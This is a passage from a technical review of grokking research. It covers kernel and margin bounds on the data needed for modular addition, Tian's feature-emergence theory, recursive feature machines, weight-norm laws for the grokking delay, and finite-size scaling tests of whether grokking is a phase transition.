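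A kernel method cannot do this from a small sample. After n triples, its output is a combination of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which do not depend on the labels. The scrambled tables spread evenly over a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions, so the n functions can capture on average only about n/(p − 1)³ of the target's variation. Since a pair carries as much information as p triples, the share for n pairs is about np/(p − 1)³. With half the table at p = 97, that is 52%, hardly better than the 50% from memorizing the training pairs alone.

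The theorem itself states that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every p ≥ 2 and every permutation-equivariant kernel method,

- with fewer than Cp³ triples, the expected squared loss over all triples is at least half that of always outputting zero
- with fewer than Cp² pairs, the same holds for classification.

So the critical fraction for a low squared loss does not shrink as p grows. For the regression version, Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that a wide enough network can fit its training data perfectly in the kernel regime. Together, these results explain why a lazy network would fit the training data early but have a high test loss.

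Lower bounds on squared loss do not explain low test accuracy, because a model can have a high squared loss and still classify every example correctly. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.01 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one is always right, yet it has nearly the same squared loss as one that always outputs zero. Mohamadi and colleagues leave proving a lower bound on the error rate as an open problem.

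### Why small weights need less

Their upper bounds apply to networks that have left the lazy regime, and use the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, the largest absolute value of any weight. They chose this norm because Xie and Li (2024) had shown that if full-batch AdamW converges, it ends at a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss under a cap on this norm.

In the regression version, take a network with at least 8p hidden units that fits its n training triples exactly, and whose ℓ∞ norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, its squared loss, as a fraction of the loss from always outputting zero, is at most of order

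(p²/n)(log³ n + (1/p) log(1/δ)).

A fraction of about 1/p of the triples is therefore enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof first bounds how well networks with h hidden units and weights no larger than R can fit random labels. This limits the test loss of a network that fits the training data exactly to order R⁶h²(p log³ n + log(1/δ))/n. The proof then uses a wave solution like Gromov's, which solves the task with 8p hidden units and weights no larger than 1. In a network r times as wide, each unit can have r copies, and each weight can shrink by a factor of r^(1/3) because the output is cubic in the weights. R⁶h² therefore stays at about 64p² at any width.

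For classification, the relevant quantity is the margin, the smallest lead of the correct answer over the next best on any training pair, after rescaling the network so that its largest weight is 1. The theorem covers networks with at least 8p hidden units, but no more than a constant multiple of p, that fit the training pairs with a margin of order p. The eight-unit construction above has a margin of 2p, so this is a reasonable requirement. With high probability, the error rate on new pairs is then at most of order

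√(p^(5/3)/n),

again apart from logarithmic factors. The necessary fraction of the table falls as p^(−1/3).

Both bounds describe how the amount of data needed grows with p, but neither gives a usable number at p = 97. If the hidden constant in the regression bound were 1, the bound would be uninformative below about p = 30,000, even if the training set contained every triple. For an error rate of 10%, the classification bound would require 100p^(5/3) pairs, which is more than the whole table contains until p exceeds one million.

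The theorems also assume that training has found a network with small weights or a large margin. Mohamadi and colleagues say in their abstract that gradient descent can find such networks, but their evidence is experimental. They trained networks with a tiny ℓ∞ penalty, of strength 10⁻⁴ for regression and 10⁻²⁰ for classification, and the largest weight did not grow with p. The networks generalized after fitting the training data, and the NTK changed far more after the fit than before it. Smaller initial weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but delayed generalization.

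### How the waves emerge

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyzes how the hidden units learn in a two-layer network trained with squared loss and weight decay λ. The theory divides training into three stages.

In the first stage, the output layer learns to fit the training labels from the random features of the hidden layer, which hardly changes. The hidden layer can learn only from the gradient G that the output layer passes back to it. Let F be the matrix of hidden activations on the training examples and Y the matrix of labels, both shifted to mean zero. If F stays fixed, the output layer ends at the ridge regression solution, and G becomes

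G = λ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹ YYᵀF (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹.

If the random features can fit all the labels, G is proportional to the weight decay λ when λ is small. Weight decay then acts as the features' learning rate, and at λ = 0 the features stop changing once the fit is perfect. Tian's networks, with 2,048 hidden units and trained on 40% of the addition table for p = 71, grokked at λ = 0.0002 but not at λ = 0.

This gradient can also arise without weight decay. If the random features cannot fit every label, the remaining errors produce it, as in the polynomial task of Kumar and colleagues. G also contains a useful signal before the output layer has finished fitting. Tian suggests that Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay because their large learning rate let the hidden layer learn enough from this signal.

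In the second stage, each hidden unit learns independently. Tian simplifies G to a multiple of YYᵀF, and then the weights w of each unit follow gradient ascent on the energy function

E(w) = ½ |Yᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where X contains the training inputs and σ is the activation function. To calculate E, add up the unit's activations over all the examples with the same answer, subtract what the overall average would give, and add up the squares of these differences. A unit therefore has high energy if its activity depends strongly on the correct answer. On the full addition table, a linear unit has zero energy whatever its weights, because every number appears once with every answer.

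Tian proves that with squared activations, the full table, weight vectors of length 1 and odd p, all local maxima of E are waves with a single frequency. These are the hidden units of Gromov's solution. The theorem also ties the phases of the two inputs together, which is too restrictive. Shifting every value of the first input by the same amount only relabels the answers, so it turns one maximum into another with a different phase. Untied phases are also necessary, because otherwise the network could not distinguish a sum from its negative.

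The third stage begins when the hidden units have learned enough to affect each other's gradients. Units with similar activations now push each other apart. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, the energy function has maxima only at the missing ones, so the remaining units move towards those.

The prediction about data comes from asking when the waves remain maxima if only n random pairs are available. Tian proves that they do, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is at least a constant times

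p log(p/δ).

The critical fraction should then fall as (log p)/p. Groups whose operation depends on the order of the elements, such as permutations, can need more data because the bound grows with the square of the feature's dimension.

### Tian's theorems and approximations

The formula for G is exact if the hidden layer stays fixed, and the energy function is exact if G has the simplified form. Simplifying G is an approximation that relies on a lemma, which requires any two training inputs to have nearly the same inner product. In modular addition, the inner product is 1 if two inputs share a number in the same position and 0 otherwise, compared with a squared length of 2 for each input.

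The lemma also treats FᵀF and FFᵀ as multiples of the identity matrix. Both can have this form only if there are about as many hidden units as training examples. In the run with p = 71 there were 2,048 units and 2,016 examples, and Tian found that both matrices stayed diagonal to within 8%. But the formula for G contains the inverses, and thousands of small off-diagonal entries can still make the inverse of a matrix far from diagonal.

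The data bound concerns the shape of the energy function and does not guarantee that training reaches the waves. With 20% of the table at p = 127, networks trained with Adam learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005, where they reached features with much higher energy. The waves were still maxima, but the larger steps took the networks past them. The bound also does not prove that networks fail with less data. Tian proves memorization only in the extreme case where all the training pairs have the same answer.

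### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking with a recursive feature machine, which learns features without a neural network or gradient descent. It uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix M, such as

K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)².

M starts as the identity matrix, and each iteration has two steps:

1. Solve kernel regression exactly on the training data with the current M.
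2. At each training input, calculate how the predictions change with each input coordinate. Average the outer products of these gradients, and use the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

The second step stretches the input space along directions that affect the predictions and shrinks it along the others.

Training error was zero at every iteration. For addition modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed constant for about the first eight iterations. Test loss then fell sharply, and accuracy rose to 100% within the 30 iterations of the run. The loss on the correct answer's output alone followed the same pattern, so averaging over 61 outputs had not hidden any earlier progress.

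The first kernel fails because it treats two pairs as similar only if they share a number in the same position, and two different pairs of this kind never have the same sum. The final M has the block form

M = (A, Cᵀ; C, A),

with the two rows of blocks separated by a semicolon. C is circulant, which means that each row is the previous one shifted by one place, so its entries depend only on the difference between the row and column numbers. A has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else.

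For two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), the blocks C and Cᵀ contribute

c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)

to xᵀMx′, where c lists the entries in the first row of C. The two differences are equal modulo p exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. If the entries of c are random with mean zero, the square of this sum is on average twice as large for pairs with the same answer as for other pairs. The new kernel therefore recognizes pairs that belong together even if they have no number in common.

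Mallinar and colleagues tested this by giving an ordinary Gaussian kernel inputs transformed with a random circulant matrix. The kernel learned no features, but it did better than the recursive machine that had to learn them. The transformed inputs also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the table at p = 61, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. How much data a network needs in practice therefore depends on whether it must find the features itself.

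Their theorem covers less than these experiments. It proves that quadratic kernels with suitable circulant matrices implement a Fourier algorithm for modular subtraction, and the same argument works for addition. But it assumes a separate matrix for each answer and training on all p² pairs, so it gives no critical fraction. It also does not show that the iterations lead to circulant matrices.

The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues covers only kernels chosen before training, so the recursive machine doesn't contradict it. Unlike gradient descent without a penalty, the machine can keep improving its features even when its training error is zero, because its second step changes M regardless of the error.

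### The critical fraction and the missing delay

The proofs give three different growth laws for the amount of data:

| Result | Number of pairs | Fraction at p = 97, ignoring constants and other logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues: necessary for a fixed symmetric kernel to reach low squared loss | Cp² | the same for every p |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: sufficient for a low error rate with a large margin | p^(5/3) | 22% |
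| Tian: sufficient for waves to remain energy maxima | p ln p | 4.7% |

If the training set is random, these networks need not much fewer than p ln p training pairs. A network with separate weights for the two positions learns nothing about a number that never appears in the first position, and it takes about p ln p random pairs (444 at p = 97) for every number to appear there. Ordinary addition has a similar minimum, since it takes about p independent equations to determine the embeddings.

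Mohamadi et al. and Tian each report that experiments support their own growth law. From p = 50 to p = 200, the critical fraction should fall by 37% under Mohamadi et al.'s p^(5/3) law and by 66% under Tian's p ln p law, so the same networks can hardly follow both. However, the two sets of experiments used different losses and penalties. A faster fall also would not contradict Mohamadi et al.'s theorem, which only gives an amount of data that is sufficient. The experiments therefore do not settle which law the true threshold follows.

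The bounds are consistent with the argument of Kumar and colleagues that grokking requires an intermediate amount of data, but none of these results gives the length of the delay. Mohamadi and colleagues compare what a network can do inside and outside the lazy regime, but do not calculate when it leaves that regime. In Tian's theory, G is proportional to λ, which suggests a delay proportional to 1/λ, but Tian leaves the timing of the transitions between stages to future work. For the recursive machine, the number of iterations before generalization is known only from measurement.

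Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, come closer to solving the dynamics. They study gradient flow for a model that represents a table with several indices as a sum of products of weights. With three indices, their target is closely related to modular addition. They expand the loss as a power series in time and try to sum it for very large systems, but they fully solve only the case of a symmetric table with two indices. Their loss covers every entry of the table, so a solution for three indices would give the speed of learning but not a delay between training and test performance.

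## Tests of the predicted delays and transitions in trained networks

The theories of modular addition do not give the length of the delay, so researchers have tried to find a law for it by measurement. Three papers with three authors in common relate the delay to the norm of the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., March 2026) links it to how far the weights shrink. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong et al., May 2026) fits a similar law at one setting and uses it to predict the delay at others. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., June 2026) holds the norm fixed and measures how long networks then take to generalize.

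| Paper | Law | Networks and tasks | Runs | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, March | delay ∝ ln(V_mem/V_post)/γ | one-layer transformer on modular addition and multiplication; two-layer network on sparse parity | 293 | measured in the same runs |
| Truong and colleagues, May | delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*)/(2κηλ) | transformers and multilayer networks, mainly on modular arithmetic | 10 to calibrate, 46 to test | κ and V* fitted at one setting |
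| Truong and colleagues, June | time ∝ exp(αρ) | two-layer network and one-layer attention model, mainly on modular addition | 12–16 per setting | α fitted, norm scale measured for each task |

V is the squared norm of the weights. V_mem is its value when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_post is its value after generalization. The March and May papers measure the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy. The June paper measures the time from the start of training to 90% test accuracy.

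### A shrinking norm as a clock

Under weight decay alone, V shrinks at a rate of about 2ηλ per step, so it takes about ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) steps to fall from V_mem to V_post. The March law has this form, with a measured rate γ in place of 2ηλ.

With AdamW and ηλ = 0.001, the squared norm shrank at a fitted rate of 0.0014. Weight decay alone would shrink it at a rate of 0.002, so the gradient slowed the shrinking by 30%. Truong and colleagues conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by 41% because they compare the fitted rate with ηλ, which is the rate for the norm, not its square.

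The reported fits support the law less strongly than their R² values suggest. For λ between 0.1 and 1, all 40 runs generalized, and a straight line fitted the time to generalization against 1/λ with R² = 0.97, but that time includes memorization. By the paper's norm-adjusted figures, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 lengthened the delay itself about twelvefold, whereas the law predicts a factor of 8.5. The fit against 1/η, where η is the learning rate, had R² = 0.92, but cutting η by a factor of 20 lengthened training by a factor of 119, and the fitted line gives negative times at the two largest learning rates.

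For seven moduli from 53 to 127, measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. Three of the averages are:

| Modulus | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 2,086 | 1,679 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 950 | 1,322 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 585 | 1,004 |

The paper reports using the fitted rate for these predictions, but the printed values match a rate of 2ηλ. With the fitted rate they would be almost 40% higher. The law predicts the direction of the trend correctly but understates its size. From the smallest modulus to the largest, the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay falls by a factor of only 1.7. V_post is also known only after the network has generalized.

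To forecast the delay before grokking occurs, Truong and colleagues estimate the rate and the final norm from the first 100 steps after memorization. Over 60 runs, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 were too long. All 60 runs used the same settings, and their delays varied by only about 19%. Always guessing the average delay would have given an error of roughly 15%.

The law also applies only if the network memorizes first. At λ = 1, networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent never memorized, because weight decay drove their weights almost to zero. On sparse parity, training and test accuracy rose together in all 15 runs while the norm grew. The paper counts this as a successful prediction, since under its theorem a delay requires the norm to fall. But plentiful training data would also explain the missing delay. The theorem also cannot hold for grokking in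 general, because the networks of Kumar and colleagues generalized late while their norms rose.

### Predicting other settings

The May paper replaces V_post with a threshold V*, the squared norm at which test accuracy reaches 50%. Truong and colleagues calibrated V* = 2,501 and κ = 0.252 on runs with p = 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. For a typical V_mem of 11,800, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

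They then predicted 26 runs of the one-layer transformer at other learning rates and weight decays, with an average error of 17.7%, about as low as the random variation between runs allows. The delays covered a 41-fold range, but ηλ alone varied by a factor of 20, so much of the accuracy comes from the 1/(ηλ) scaling that ridge regression also produces. Adding eight multilayer networks without attention raised the error only to 18.0%, but this is a weak test of transfer between architectures because four of the ten calibration runs already used such networks.

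With other moduli included, the error over all 46 runs was 23.3%, and it reached 69.5% at p = 53. With the published norms, the formula predicts earlier generalization at p = 53 (about 2,100 steps) than at p = 113 (about 3,400), but the networks generalized later at p = 53 (about 8,100 steps) than at p = 113 (about 2,600).

Truong and colleagues suggest making V* a fixed fraction of V_mem, because that ratio varied less between settings than V* did. But the logarithm would then be constant, so for a given κ the formula would predict the same delay for every modulus, regardless of the norm.

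### The gradient after memorization

Under gradient descent with weight decay, each step changes the squared norm to

V_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)²V_t − 2η(1 − ηλ) θ·∇L + η²‖∇L‖².

The middle part is the cross-term, which is positive when the gradient step pushes the weights outward. The proof in the May paper makes it negligible by assuming that after memorization

‖∇L‖ ≤ cηλ‖θ‖, with c < 1.

Truong and colleagues paraphrase this condition as the gradient being small compared with weight decay. That would only require ‖∇L‖ to be well below λ‖θ‖, which is a thousand times weaker than the original condition when η = 0.001.

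At the moment of memorization, the measured gradient was about 0.05, below the limit of about 0.1, so the assumption held. It fails once weight decay starts to disturb the fit, because the gradient must then restore what weight decay removes. In the two-weight network of Boursier and colleagues, for example, the gradient has size 2λ/‖θ‖ as the weights move along the curve uv = 1, and it cancels a fraction 4/V² of the shrinking from weight decay. That fraction is 1.6% at V = 16 and reaches 100% at V = 2, where the norm stops falling. The assumption would require V to stay above 2/η.

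The assumption also conflicts with another result in the same paper. As Lyu and colleagues pointed out, rescaling a homogeneous network never changes its predicted classes, so generalization requires the weights to change direction. In the main experiments, the weights had turned by about 47° when the network generalized. If they had obeyed the assumption, they would have turned by less than 0.2° in 3,000 steps.

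Truong and colleagues acknowledge that AdamW violates the assumption even when the gradient is small. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so the step can remain close to η. Over 220,000 weights, these steps can have a combined length of up to 0.47, compared with 0.11 for the weight-decay step. The constant κ corrects for this effect. Its measured value ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across architectures, and nobody has derived it from AdamW's settings.

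The paper also has a theorem for the smallest angle the weights must turn. A version with one constant fitted at p = 89 predicted 47.2° for p = 97, close to the measured 47.8°. Without the fitted constant, the theorem does not establish this limit. It treats the network as linear around the memorizing weights, and the worst-case error of that approximation is about 1,450 in output units. The wrong answers lead the right ones by only about 800, so the theorem does not rule out zero rotation.

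### Holding the norm fixed

Experiments in the May and June papers change the norm directly to test whether it causes the delay, which correlations alone can't show. In May, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at its memorization value in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six generalized within 30,000 steps, while three unmodified runs generalized within 4,000. Shrinking all the weights by 10% at memorization had little effect, although the formula predicted a delay about 420 steps shorter.

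The June experiments show that a frozen norm can delay generalization without preventing it. Truong and colleagues first trained networks normally and recorded the norm at which they generalized. They then trained new networks and, after every step, rescaled all the weights so that the norm stayed at ρ times that value. For addition modulo 59 with η = 0.001, the median times were:

| Held norm ρ | Steps to 90% test accuracy |
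|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

At ρ = 1.30, no run generalized within 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that the high norm prevents generalization. Rescaling the norm once and then releasing it had little effect, because the optimizer soon restored the usual norm.

Across four moduli, one exponent of about 7.5 fitted the times with R² = 0.996 for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15. The model has a free offset for each modulus, so it fits five parameters to twelve median times. At higher learning rates, the published times imply exponents closer to 9. The exponential overestimates the delay at ρ = 1.30. At p = 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 did not generalize, and Truong and colleagues excluded that modulus from the fit. They have not derived the exponent.

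An attention model without layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, had an exponent of about 15, estimated from a line through only three medians. With layer normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the time by at most a factor of about two. The delay at high norms did not fully carry over to sparse parity.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that the norm affects the delay in networks without normalization. They also rule out a fixed threshold, since the networks generalized at whichever norm they were held at. They do not confirm the logarithmic law of the March and May papers, because that law describes a norm that is free to fall.

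### Finite-size scaling

A real phase transition is sharp only in an infinitely large system. Physicists therefore study several finite sizes and look for trends, a method called finite-size scaling. At a transition, the change gets steeper and fluctuations keep growing as the system gets larger, and the curves for different sizes cross near a common point. A crossover can also look sharp, but it stays smooth in the infinite limit and its fluctuations level off.

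*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applies this method to a two-layer transformer on modular addition, with the modulus p as the size and the fraction f of the table used for training as the control. Its order parameter is

m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others),

measured on the network's internal representations of unseen pairs. A high value means that a few directions dominate, as they do when the network has learned a few waves. The main sweep covered 13 primes and 10 data fractions, with 50 random initializations each. A finer sweep near the transition covered six primes from 149 to 397.

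To compare sizes, the study uses a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets average over the 50 runs. If every run ends with the same nonzero m, then U = 2/3. If one run in ten ends at 1 and the others at 0, U is −2.3. A deep negative minimum is therefore a sign of two coexisting states, as in a first-order transition.

The curves for different primes crossed near f = 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in the finer one, with no significant drift as p grew. This is consistent with a transition, but it is hard to reconcile with the data bounds for modular addition if those bounds describe the true threshold. Between p = 149 and p = 397, the critical fraction should fall by 28% if the number of pairs needed grows as p^(5/3), and by 55% if it grows as p ln p. Every run stopped at 40,000 steps, so the measured boundary may partly mark where training becomes too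 slow.

For the fluctuations, the study compares a power law, which grows without limit, with the curve 1 − exp(−bp), which levels off. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a model fits and penalizes extra parameters. The power law's AIC was better by 11.4 points in the main sweep and 16.8 in the finer one, a strong preference on the usual scale. But the alternative curve's slope decreases from the start, so it would also fit poorly if the fluctuations crossed over from growing faster than p to leveling off. The paper describes this as a test against one simple alternative.

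The order of the transition remains unresolved. In the main sweep, the minimum of U extrapolated to 0.00 ± 0.16 for infinite p, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the finer sweep, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. Yet the values of m from individual runs formed a single group even at the largest primes, where a first-order transition should produce two groups.

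The cumulant U may also be misleading here. The paper describes m as positive, but m is a logarithm and is negative whenever the five strongest directions hold less than half the variance. If the average of m passes through zero, U falls to about zero at that point, even when the runs are just normally distributed around one state.

### Avalanches, entropy and glass

Two studies from April 2026 look for critical behaviour in other quantities. One applies finite-size scaling to gradient avalanches, or bursts of gradient activity, in models of eight sizes. Near a continuous transition, avalanches should occur at all scales, and only the system's size should limit the largest. However, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* objects to using width, depth or parameter count as the size, because changing any of these also changes the kind of model.

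The other study uses spectral entropy, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions and low when a few dominate. It reports a power law with an exponent of 1.65, but the fit is too loose to identify the type of transition, since an R² of 0.543 leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang et al., 2025) compares grokking to the extremely slow settling of a glass, the disordered state a liquid gets stuck in when it cools too fast to crystallize. The network's weights correspond to the particles and the training loss to the energy. Memorization is the rapid cooling, and generalization is the slow settling. Zhang and co-authors estimated how many weight settings a transformer has at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no bottleneck on the way from memorizing to generalizing settings, and they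 reject the idea of a barrier between the two states. An optimizer designed to explore these settings more evenly removed the delay and found generalizing solutions with large norms.

A missing entropy bottleneck is evidence against the barrier-crossing account, at least for those networks. It does not by itself establish a glass, because the models with slow modes have no barrier either. The four possibilities differ in what an experimenter should see:

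| | Many runs near the boundary | Larger systems | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | two separate groups | the groups become more distinct | runs jump after random waits, and the result depends on the direction from which a setting is changed |
| Continuous transition | one broad group | fluctuations grow as a power of size, and rescaled curves coincide | waits grow steadily longer towards a fixed boundary |
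| Crossover | one group | fluctuations level off | the change stays smooth |
| Glass | results depend on how fast and how long each network trained | no sharp boundary is necessary | progress slows with age, and the apparent boundary keeps moving |

The most useful test would be to repeat the finite-size sweep with ten times as many steps. If the crossing stays near a fraction of 0.4, the boundary is more likely to be real. If it keeps moving to smaller fractions, the original sweep was measuring slow training.

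### Review and reproduction

The three delay-law papers and the finite-size study are preprints. Much of the theory they build on has passed peer review. NeurIPS published the embedding theory of Liu and colleagues and the two-phase analysis of Boursier and colleagues. ICLR published *Omnigrok* and the papers by Kumar, Lyu, Rubin and their colleagues, and ICML published the data bounds of Mohamadi and colleagues. The glass paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

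The best-reproduced result is that the delay scales roughly as 1/(ηλ) when weight decay drives it. Kim and Pracher and colleagues found this independently in different networks, and in the May experiments the delay scaled as η^−1.02. Other groups have also reported that networks tend to generalize at a characteristic norm, though Truong and colleagues note that the closest study, by Manir and Rupa, used one run per configuration.

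The more specific laws have not been independently replicated, and some results differ even between the March and May papers. In the March paper, only three of ten runs with weight decay λ = 2 generalized, after more than 40,000 steps on average. The May paper includes three runs with the same weight decay and learning rate that generalized after about 1,400 steps. The two sets of runs used different batch sizes and amounts of training data, but neither law accounts for such a large difference.

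### Does grokking matter outside small tasks?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) raise a more general objection in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a peer-reviewed ICML position paper. They argue that phenomena such as grokking have little evidence of occurring in practical applications, so explaining them only in narrow settings has limited value. The experiments here are narrow in this sense, since nearly all use modular arithmetic, and *Omnigrok* had to enlarge the initial weights to produce a clear delay on handwritten digits.

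A narrow setting can still test a broad theory, and Jeffares and van der Schaar accept this as a good use of such phenomena. Truong and colleagues say they chose modular arithmetic because its generalizing solution is known, which lets researchers measure the quantities in a theory directly. Weight decay, lazy training and the growth of weak features also affect networks that never grok, so a model of grokking is useful beyond these tasks to the extent that it correctly predicts how those processes behave elsewhere. The delay laws have not yet been tested in that way.
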